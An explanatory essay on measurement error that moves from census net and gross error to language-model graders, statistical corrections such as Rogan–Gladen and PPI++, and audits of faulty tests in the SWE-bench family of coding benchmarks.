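| **Correctly in the census** | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| **Not correctly in the census** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The five people in the bottom-right inner cell were on neither list, so counting everyone who was on at least one list would give only 995. The neighbourhood's census count of 1,000 is exactly right because 50 duplicates offset 50 omissions, much as errors offset each other in the national count.

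To estimate the population, the Bureau multiplies the census count by the share of records that are correct and divides by the match rate, the share of people in the survey who match a census record. In the neighbourhood both rates are 95%, so they cancel and the estimate equals the count. Leaving imputed records aside, the net error is zero whenever the two rates are equal, whether both are 99% or both are 80%.

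### Where the estimate can go wrong

**Independence.** The Bureau keeps the survey's staff, address lists and processing separate from those of the census. But this doesn't help with people who avoid all government surveys or live in homes that are hard to find. Suppose 800 people are easy to reach, with a 95% chance of being in each system, and 200 are hard to reach, with a 50% chance. On average, 860 people will be in the census, 860 in the survey and 772 in both, so the formula gives 860 × 860 / 772, or about 958. It misses 42 of the 1,000 people even though the two systems are independent within each group.

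Calculating each group separately solves the problem here. The estimates are 760 × 760 / 722 = 800 for the easy group and 100 × 100 / 50 = 200 for the hard group. The Bureau did the same in 2000, with more than 400 groups defined by characteristics such as age, sex, race and whether people owned their homes. In 2010 it switched to a regression model that uses similar characteristics. Neither approach can correct for differences the Bureau hasn't recorded, such as how much people distrust the government.

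These differences cause what statisticians call correlation bias, which birth and death records can help detect. The Bureau calculated from births, deaths, immigration and emigration that there should have been 96.9 Black men per 100 Black women aged 30–49 in 2000. The census had 88.5 and the survey-based estimate was only 88.9, so the survey evidently missed many of the same men the census had missed.

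A similar gap exists for young children. In 2020 the survey put the net error for children under five at −2.79%, but the middle estimate from birth and other records was −5.4%. The National Academies treats the records as generally more accurate. We would expect this gap if the census and the survey tend to miss the same children.

**Matching errors.** A missed match makes M too small and the estimate too large. If the clerks overlooked 9 of the 855 matches in the 1,000-person neighbourhood, the estimate would rise to 1,011. Missing about 1% of the matches therefore produces a false undercount of about 1%, four times the national net error in 2020.

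To test this, the Bureau had its best clerks redo the 2000 matching in some of the areas. They changed the classification of 0.62% of the census records they checked, but most of the changes offset one another, so Mulry reports a net difference rate of only 0.20%.

Duplicates distort the estimate most when the clerks mistake them for correct records. In the neighbourhood, counting all 50 duplicates as correct would make C 1,000 instead of 950. The estimate would rise to 1,053, so a census with an exact total would appear to have missed 5% of the population.

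The 2020 survey, conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic, failed to get an interview at 16.8% of occupied addresses, up from 3.6% in 2010. Clerks couldn't classify 11.6% of the sampled census records as correct or incorrect, up from 4.8%. The published standard errors cover only sampling error. The National Academies warns that some of the group errors might not be distinguishable from zero if the Bureau could account for every source of error.

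### How the 2000 undercount became an overcount

In March 2001 the Bureau estimated from a survey that the 2000 census had a net undercount of 1.18%, or 3.3 million people. An undercount was expected, since every earlier survey of this kind had shown one. The survey had gone well, with interviews at almost 99% of the homes that were occupied when interviewers called. But it had turned up fewer duplicates than the 1990 survey, which made the Bureau's staff suspicious.

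In 2000, the Bureau scanned the names on census forms into a computer for the first time. It could then search the whole country for another record with the same name and birth date as each person in the two samples. From this search, the Bureau estimated that the census contained 5.8 million duplicates, many of them far from the sampled blocks where the clerks had looked.

A college student might be counted twice, once on the dormitory's list and once on a form the parents filled in at home. Clerks who checked the parents' block would find the student's record, hear from the parents that the student lived there, and mark the record correct. Other duplicates came from second homes, moves and children in shared custody. In a quarter of the cases where both records were for homes, households had mailed in both forms, although the Bureau had considered mailed forms its most reliable source.

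In October 2001 the U.S. Census Bureau's *Report of the Executive Steering Committee for Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation Policy* (2001) concluded that the March estimate had overstated the undercount by at least 3 million people. The final revision, in March 2003, gave a net overcount of 0.49%, or 1.3 million. The National Research Council's *The 2000 Census* (2004) shows how each correction contributed, here as percentages of the census count with overcounts positive:

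| | Net error |
|---|---|
| March 2001 estimate | −1.19 |
| Distant duplicates among the census records | +1.03 |
| Other corrections to the census records | +0.89 |
| People in the survey who also had a census record elsewhere | +0.40 |
| Adjustment for men missed by both systems | −0.62 |
| **March 2003 estimate** | **+0.49** |

(Two corrections too small to matter are left out, and the figures are rounded.)

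The "other corrections" also combined errors in opposite directions. When the Bureau re-examined a sample of records with better information, it estimated that the original survey had accepted 2.7 million erroneous records and rejected 0.7 million correct ones. Only the difference of 2.0 million affected the net result.

Some of the new figures depended on assumptions. The computer could show that two records belonged to the same person but not which was in the right place. The Bureau assumed that a dormitory record was right and the matching household record was wrong. For most other pairs it had no evidence favoring either record, so it set the probabilities so that half of the linked records would count as correct.

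The adjustment for missing men had an even larger effect for some groups. For Black people, it moved the net error by 2.4 percentage points, from an overcount of about 0.5% to an undercount of 1.9%. Whether the result for this group was an overcount or an undercount therefore depended on assuming that the estimates for women were right and that the sex ratios from birth and death records could be used to estimate how many men were missing.

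The revised estimate was most likely better, at least for the duplicates. Expert clerks agreed with 95% of the distant duplicates the computer had identified, and a separate search using administrative records found 6.7 million duplicates in all, which suggests that 5.8 million was too low. Birth and death records gave an estimated net undercount of 0.12%, so both methods put the national error close to zero, though on opposite sides. On three occasions, the Bureau considered adjusting the official count and decided against it. It has not used the later surveys to revise the census either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* (2025).

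The 2000 survey was much better at measuring net error than gross error. If a person's census record was too incomplete to match, the Bureau's procedure classed the record as erroneous and the person as omitted. This added one error to each side, which inflated both gross figures but left the net error unchanged. Mulry therefore sets aside the survey's total for omissions and reasons that a census with 5.8 million duplicates and a net overcount of 1.3 million must have missed at least 4.5 million people. The 2010 report was the first to publish official estimates of the components, using separate definitions of a "correct" record for net and gross error.

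### Checking the answers as well as the count

The census can count a person once, at the right address, but record the wrong age or race. To measure these errors, the Bureau asks a sample of households the census questions again and calculates the net and gross difference rates for each answer category, such as "owns the home". The reinterview serves as the reference judgement, so the gross difference rate is the share of people whose answer changed.

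The U.S. Census Bureau's *2010 Census Content Reinterview Survey Evaluation Report* gives gross difference rates ranging from 1.0% for sex to 6.0% for race. In Puerto Rico, which the Bureau analysed separately, the rate for race was 22.2%.

Errors in recording people's sex can offset each other. After the 2000 survey, analysts found that the sex recorded in the survey disagreed with the census more often than they had expected. Mulry reports that this may have happened because interviewers entered sex on their laptops by pressing 1 or 2, which are adjacent keys. Slips in either direction are about equally easy to make, so together they would barely change the counts of men and women.

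The gross difference rate is hard to interpret without knowing how common the category is. The index of inconsistency takes this into account by dividing the rate by the disagreement expected by chance. If p is the share of people in the category according to the census and q the share according to the reinterview, that chance disagreement is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which equals 1 − p_e in the formula for kappa. The gross difference rate equals 1 − p_o, so

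index = (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e) = 1 − κ

The index also measures how much of the variation in people's answers is noise. If someone answers "yes" with probability r each time, two answers disagree with probability 2r(1 − r), as with two runs of a model. This is twice the variance of a single answer, so half the gross difference rate estimates the average random variance of a single answer. When p and q are equal, half of the index's denominator is p(1 − p), the total variance of the answers. The index is the ratio of these two variances, so an index of 20% means that a fifth of the total variance comes from people answering inconsistently.

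Two questions with the same gross difference rate can have very different indexes. Suppose 2% of people change their answer and the net difference is zero. If half the population is in the category, chance disagreement is 50%, so the index is 4%. If only 2% is in the category, chance disagreement is 3.92%, so the index is 51%, just above the level at which the Bureau regards answers as unreliable. In the rare category, half of the people who said "yes" in the census said "no" in the reinterview, and an equal number switched from "no" to "yes".

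The National Research Council reports that only 3.9% of the people whom clerks matched between the 2000 survey and the census fell into different racial or ethnic groups in the two sources. But for American Indians and Alaska Natives living off reservations, the figure was 35.7%. Many people identified as American Indian in one source and as White or another race in the other. Because the American Indian group is small, these people were a large fraction of it, while they were a negligible fraction of the much larger White group.

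## An AI grader whose false passes and false fails balance

Like a census, a language model that grades answers can err in both directions, passing bad answers and failing good ones. Evaluators use language models as graders because a program can't check essays, advice and explanations against a fixed wording, and paying people to read thousands of them is slow and expensive. The grader receives a question, an answer and usually some marking instructions, and returns a verdict. It may instead pick the better of two models' answers, in which case a model's score is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins.

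Such a grader's sensitivity, q1, is the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity, q0, is the share of wrong answers it fails. In the four-cell table, these are a/(a + c) and d/(b + d). Unlike net and gross error, they do not depend on how many of a model's answers are right, provided that the grader's chance of passing a right answer, and its chance of passing a wrong one, are the same for every model.

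### The one accuracy at which the score is exact

Suppose a model gets a share θ of the items right. The grader passes q1 of the right answers and 1 − q0 of the wrong ones, so the expected score is

q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ) = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0)

The score is exact when the false passes, (1 − q0)(1 − θ), equal the false fails, (1 − q1)θ. Solving for θ gives the balance point:

θ = (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1)

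The main example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* is a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Its balance point is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. At that accuracy a model gives three right answers for every wrong one, which exactly makes up for the grader being three times as likely to err on a wrong answer. On a test of 1,000 items, we would expect these results:

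| Right answers | False passes | False fails | Wrong verdicts | Answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 135 | 55 | 190 | 630 |
| 650 | 105 | 65 | 170 | 690 |
| **750** | **75** | **75** | **150** | **750** |
| 850 | 45 | 85 | 130 | 810 |
| 950 | 15 | 95 | 110 | 870 |

The model with 750 right answers scores exactly 75%, although the grader gets 150 verdicts wrong. The grader overrates every weaker model and underrates every stronger one. It makes 20 fewer mistakes on the model with 850 right answers, but that model's score is four points too low because fewer of the mistakes cancel.

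When a model's true accuracy rises ten points, from 75% to 85%, its score rises only six. The factor of 0.6 is q0 + q1 − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. The sampling noise doesn't shrink with the gap, so detecting the gain takes about three times as many items as with a perfect grader. When J is zero, the score contains no information about the model. For example, a grader that passed 75% of answers at random would give every model a score of 75%, and that score would be correct for any model whose true accuracy was 75%.

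Comparing average scores on a single model is therefore a poor test of a grader. An evaluator who checked this grader only on the 75% model would find no bias and might trust it on models where the bias is large.

### A near-exact balance in UDHRBench

Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, put 1,124 questions about human rights to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, a Qatari model. Experts then judged whether each response was consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Leaving out borderline responses and refusals, 3,356 responses had a clear expert verdict, and versions of the same four models graded them. If a pass means that a response is consistent with the Declaration, the graders made these errors when given detailed instructions:

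| Grader | False passes | False fails | Net error | Gross error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 112 | 252 | −4.2% | 10.8% |
| Grok | 229 | 153 | +2.3% | 11.4% |
| Gemini | 198 | 195 | +0.1% | 11.7% |
| Fanar | 318 | 16 | +13.5% | 14.9% |

(Fanar's safety filter blocked many requests, so it graded only 2,237 responses.)

Fanar made about twenty false passes for every false fail, while ChatGPT made more than twice as many false fails as false passes. Gemini's false passes and false fails almost exactly cancelled out, so its average was by far the closest to the experts', even though it made the most mistakes of the three graders that marked every response. The balance also depended on the prompt. Gemini made 189 false passes and 224 false fails with shorter instructions, and 206 false passes and 145 false fails with four worked examples.

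Gemini's overall sensitivity was 91.4% and its specificity was 82.0%, which put the balance point at 67.6%. The experts passed 67.3% of the responses, so the average was exact because the four models' combined pass rate happened to be close to the balance point. The individual models' pass rates were not:

| Model graded | Experts' pass rate | Gemini's pass rate | Pass rate predicted by the formula |
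|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86.7% | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Fanar | 79.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Gemini | 57.6% | 58.7% | 60.2% |
| Grok | 51.9% | 55.8% | 56.1% |

The last column applies the expected-score formula to each model, using the grader's overall sensitivity and specificity. The predictions for ChatGPT and Grok are within a point of the scores the grader gave. The grader marked ChatGPT down and Grok up by about as much as we would expect if it had treated them identically, which reduced ChatGPT's lead from 35 points to 25. Fanar's score is five points above the prediction, too large a gap to attribute to chance, so the grader was evidently more lenient with Fanar's responses than with the others'.

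### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows q0 and q1 can run the formula backwards:

true pass rate = (score + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

For the model that scored 81%, this gives (0.81 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 85%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

In practice evaluators have to estimate q0 and q1 from a calibration set, a smaller group of items that both people and the grader have marked. A confidence interval for the corrected score must therefore include the uncertainty in those estimates as well as in the score itself. If the test has n items and the calibration set has m1 right answers and m0 wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

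[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

where p is the raw score and θ the corrected one. The first term shrinks as the grader marks more items, which is cheap, but only more human labels can shrink the other two. Dividing by the square of Youden's J makes all three larger, nearly tripling them when J is 0.6. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 human labels, intervals built this way contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time at every accuracy. Intervals that ignored the grader's errors almost never did, except at a few accuracies.

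*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates that correcting this grader's scores takes about 200 human labels for an interval less than ten points wide. But that example assumes a raw score of 30%, which corrects to a true pass rate of 0%, and the lower half of the interval is cut off because a pass rate can't be negative. For the model at 75%, the variance formula gives a requirement of about 500 human labels, even if the grader marks an unlimited number of answers.

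With a grader this inaccurate, it would be better to skip the correction, ignore the grader and have people mark a random sample of the model's answers. About 290 labels would give an interval of the same width. The paper finds that, for a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity, the correction beats human marking alone only if both exceed about 85%, and even then only over a range of pass rates around 50%. None of the seven graders the paper tested on human preference votes met the condition for beating human marking alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

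### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a different way to combine many machine verdicts with a few human ones. It measures the grader's net error on the calibration set and subtracts it from the score on the test set. It doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, so it avoids dividing by J. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human pass rate on the calibration set and adjusts it using the grader:

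estimate = human pass rate in calibration + λ × (grader's test score − grader's calibration score)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance, so a poor grader gets little weight and the estimate stays close to the human pass rate. In the example with a model at 75%, λ would be about 0.6 and the method would need roughly 185 human labels, compared with 290 when using human labels alone and 500 with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

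 That value of λ, 0.6, applies when the grader has marked far more answers than people have.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples whenever the calibration and test items come from the same source and the grader is imperfect but better than chance. They also used both methods to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. They used 10% of the votes (40 to 50 labels) for calibration. The 90% confidence intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average. Those from the Rogan–Gladen correction were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information.

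The same experiment shows how a biased grader can look reliable by luck. When GPT-5.2 compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval around the raw win rate nearly always contained the true value because GPT-5.2's errors canceled out. When it compared Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B, the interval never contained the true value.

The Rogan–Gladen correction works better when the calibration items have a different pass rate from the test items. Suppose an evaluator calibrates the 30%/10% grader on the model at 75% and then tests the model at 85%. The net error on the calibration set is zero, so basic prediction-powered inference leaves the score at 81%. PPI++, with λ at 0.6, gives 0.75 + 0.6 × (0.81 − 0.75), or 78.6%, which is even further from the true 85%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 85% because it adjusts the score using only the two error rates, which have not changed.

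*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ is unbiased on a new model only if λ is 1/J (1.67 here), which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction. An evaluator who reuses one set of human labels for many models therefore has to accept the extra noise from dividing by J.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a method for evaluators with few human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction first estimates the grader's error rates and then treats them as fixed, so a few unrepresentative labels can distort the result. Their method estimates the error rates and the model's failure rate together, and keeps the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This introduces a small bias but reduces the variance. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++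 and similar methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also divided the items by the grader's confidence.

### The Chatbot Arena test

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also tests the Rogan–Gladen correction on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini grading six older models. Their true win rates ranged from 20.9% for LLaMA-13B to 85.0% for GPT-4. Each of 100 random splits used 10% of the human votes for calibration and the rest for testing. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits.

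But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, and some of the models were only six points apart. The correction's effect on the ranking of the six models therefore depended on the grader:

| Grader | Votes used for calibration | Splits with the exact ranking, raw | Splits with the exact ranking, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
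| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, so with few labels the correction mostly added noise. It helped only once the calibration set was four times as large.

### A correct average with the same wrong verdicts

The correction changes the final score but not the individual verdicts. The model at 75% still has 75 wrong answers marked as passes and 75 right answers marked as fails, and the calculation doesn't identify them. These errors cancel out in the average, but they matter to a developer who uses the grader to choose which answers to show to users or keep as training data.

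If the developer keeps only the answers that passed, 75 of the 750 will be wrong. The filter also throws away 250 answers, of which 75 were right. The same filter does much worse on a weaker model that gets 300 of 1,000 answers right. It passes 270 right answers and 210 wrong ones, so 44% of what the developer keeps is wrong. Correcting the raw score of 48% gives exactly 30%, the model's true accuracy, but the wrong answers remain in the filtered set.

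The errors also don't cancel when developers use the verdicts as rewards in training, because each false pass rewards a wrong answer and each false fail withholds a reward from a different answer that was right. Reducing these errors requires a better grader or people to check individual verdicts. This also holds for test suites that grade code.

### When the error rates depend on the model

Reusing a calibration set also assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found reason to doubt this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They collected 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This gives a false pass when both models choose the same wrong option, and a false fail when the graded model is right and the key is wrong. When two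 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options.

Suppose the answer key is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 5 that the key has wrong. The model and the key are both wrong on another 15, and they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those. The model therefore gets 9 false passes and 5 false fails, for a score of 64. A stronger model gets 90 right, including 13 that the key has wrong. It and the key are both wrong on 7, and they give the same wrong answer on 4 of those, so it gets 4 false passes and 13 false fails, for a score of 81. The measured gap between the models is 17 points, although the true gap is 30.

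Kim and colleagues found that each key inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. The inflation was often largest for models from the same company. The researchers advise evaluators to measure the error rates separately for each pair of grader and model.

Small differences in error rates can reverse a comparison between two versions of one product. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example in which an update raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on both versions would show a gain of 1.7 points, smaller than the true gain but in the right direction. If its sensitivity to the new version is only 87%, the expected scores are

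- old version: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55%
- new version: 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30%

The real improvement now looks like a quarter-point loss, and testing more items would only make the evaluator more confident in that wrong conclusion.

Fiedler found a much larger reversal in real data. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with a known answer key. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But both graders were far better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers. For Mistral Large, Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. With Mistral Large as the grader, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

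| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates more than doubled the error in the comparison. Using a separate set for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead by a factor of three.

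Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before sharing a calibration set, and treating a clear difference as a reason not to share. Finding no clear difference is weaker evidence in favor of sharing. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead, and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. But the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

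## Coding benchmarks whose tests reject good work and accept bad work

Code should be easier to grade than essays or advice, because evaluators can run it. The best-known coding benchmarks descend from SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from problems that people reported and fixed in open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that evaluators then run two sets of tests that the model isn't shown. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model passes the task only if its patch passes every test in both sets.

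The test suite grades each patch, and it can reject good patches or accept bad ones. Developers write tests to check their own fix, not every fix that would work. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to make type hints appear in diagrams. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The issue report doesn't include that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

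Other tests check too little. One task from Django, a web framework, involves handing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. A correct patch has to convert passwords that aren't text, such as numbers, but the tests used only text passwords. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that left out the conversion and still passed.

A suite can have both faults, since one test can require a name that the request never states while no test checks half of what was requested. A single test can also make both errors. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from a harder successor to SWE-bench. The project's developers had written an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of", and the benchmark copied their mistaken tests. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list that doesn't contain it, and passes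 only if the answer is "false". It therefore rejects a correct patch and accepts one that repeats the developers' bug.

### Auditing only the failures

OpenAI had already tried to remove faulty tasks. In 2024 it had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best models were solving about 81% of those 500, and progress had slowed. To find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

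They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the developers' fix that the description didn't mention. In another 26, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. For example, one set of developers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

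The 59.4% figure applies only to OpenAI's sample of tasks that models fail, not to the whole benchmark. Strict tests make models fail, so such a sample will contain an unusually large share of them. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that the sample can show how tests go wrong but not how often.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) shows roughly how much the selection matters. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models compare the description with the tests for all 500 tasks, and both models flagged the tests as too strict in 23% of them. The share was 85% among tasks that none of the top 30 leaderboard submissions had solved, and 5% among tasks that at least 90% of them had solved. OpenAI's sample was also poorly suited to finding loose tests, because models tend to pass the tasks that have them.

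Aggarwal and Hu then tested their flags by running code. They took 2,186 patches for the flagged tasks that had failed only the tests for the requested change and had broken nothing else. A language model loosened the test requirements that the task descriptions left open, and Aggarwal and Hu ran the patches again. On the second run, 61% (1,331) passed. If all 1,331 were right, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points.

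That is an upper bound, because a looser test can also let in wrong patches. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the language model loosen the tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read some of them and found that in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. So some of the 61% are probably wrong too.

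It is harder to show that a test suite is too strict than that it is too loose. One wrong patch that passes shows that a suite is too loose. A patch that fails may simply be wrong, so someone has to judge it against an informal description of the task before it can count as evidence that the suite is too strict.

### Auditing only the passes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the test results with the judgments of people who maintain the software. It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project, without being told who or what had written it.

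Maintainers disagree with each other and with their past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Merge rates were on average 24.2 points below the test scores after this adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. The two gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average merge rate of about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

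Only part of this gap is grading error. The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or had poor style or didn't follow the project's standards. A patch rejected for style or standards may still do everything the report asked for, and the tests weren't designed to judge style. The gap measures how far a test score overstates the share of patches that maintainers would accept unchanged. The rate of false passes, meaning patches that pass the tests but don't work, must be lower than the gap.

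METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This sets the number of false fails in the four-cell table to zero, so net and gross error are equal and the test score can only be too high. METR defended the assumption partly by saying that OpenAI's engineers had screened the benchmark for tests that reject valid fixes. OpenAI's later audit found faults in at least 82 of the 500 tasks that had passed this screening, which weakens that defence.

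METR also had maintainers review 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks, and they found one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR says it didn't choose these patches at random. Even if it had, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The average model in the study failed about 42% of its tasks, so correcting for a false-fail rate of 1 in 27 among those failures would add 1.6 points to its score, and correcting for a rate of 19% would add 8. Adding 1.6 points would hardly change METR's result, but adding 8 would offset a third of the adjusted gap if maintainers merged all of the wrongly rejected patches.

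Yu and colleagues also started with patches that had passed, but they checked them with stricter tests instead of relying on human judgement. They collected 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's original tests, all from the top 30 submissions. A language model then wrote extra tests, some designed to catch patches that look right but aren't. These tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%, and lowered the average score by 14.6 points. The leading submission fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

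Some of the extra tests were also too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which a new test required a detail peculiar to the developers' own fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the 14.6-point drop. If the new tests for those 53 tasks are left out, the drop is 11.2 points, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the corrections.

### Why a one-sided audit gives a one-sided answer

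Yu and colleagues suggest that scores on SWE-bench Verified are about 15 points too high, while Aggarwal and Hu suggest that they are up to 12 points too low. These results don't contradict each other, because each correction could only move scores in one direction. A patch has to pass every test, so adding tests can only turn passes into fails, as Wu and colleagues note. Loosening tests can only do the reverse.

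Suppose the tests pass 50 of 100 patches, but 10 of the 50 that pass are wrong and 10 of the 50 that fail are correct. The score of 50% is still accurate because the errors cancel. An auditor who checks only the passing patches finds 10 errors and concludes that the true score is 40%, while one who checks only the failing patches finds 10 errors and concludes that it is 60%. The errors they found are real, but correcting only one set would make the score less accurate. Neither auditor can see this, because each has checked only half of the patches.

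Subtracting one published correction from the other is not a reliable way to estimate the net error of SWE-bench Verified. The two studies collected their submissions at different times, so their top 30 may differ, and both corrections rely on a language model to determine what the tests should have been. Estimating net error requires a sample of both passing and failing patches from the same set.

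One-sided audits are still useful for repairing a benchmark. Checking the problems that strong models fail is a good way to find strict tests, because most of them are there. But a one-sided audit can't show how far off the score is.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the tasks outside the filter

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI developed. This benchmark has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, and each task description includes an added list of requirements that gives the model more information about what the tests check. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

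In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the new benchmark. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher decided whether it was broken. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

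It sorted the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests enforce details that the instructions don't specify.
- Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer.
- Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests don't check the whole request, so an incomplete patch can pass.

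Only low-coverage tests produce mainly false passes. The two reviews also differed most on this type. The agent-assisted review found low-coverage tests in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), while the engineers found them in 9.4% (about 69 tasks).

Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the 30% estimate counts the other 445 as sound. It is more likely to undercount loose tests than strict ones, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tasks that are too easy to pass produce few of those.

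The LessWrong post, which appeared just after OpenAI's recommendation, covers a random sample of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Its author used Claude to compare the instructions with the tests, and reports that lenient tests were the most common issue. In one task, people were supposed to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. The post also describes many lists of requirements that go far beyond what the tests check, which lets incomplete patches pass. These are one model's readings, so they don't establish how common lenient tests are, but they suggest that choosing tasks because models failed them strongly affects which faults an auditor sees.

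In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI and Reflection AI have since reviewed all 731 tasks. They also began with flagged tasks. Their own automated audits had flagged 200, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours resolving those flags. The team then reviewed the whole set, and by the end they had repaired 323 of the 531 tasks that the audits had not flagged. About two-thirds of the changes in that final review affected only the files that run the tests, but the review also found 96 tasks whose instructions omitted or contradicted something the tests checked.

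In all, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks. Their categories can be sorted by the direction of the error:

| Main fault | Tasks | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 141 | False fails |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | False fails |
| Faulty grading setup or environment | 247 | False fails |
| Tests check too little | 34 | False passes |
| Instructions give away the solution | 22 | Task too easy |
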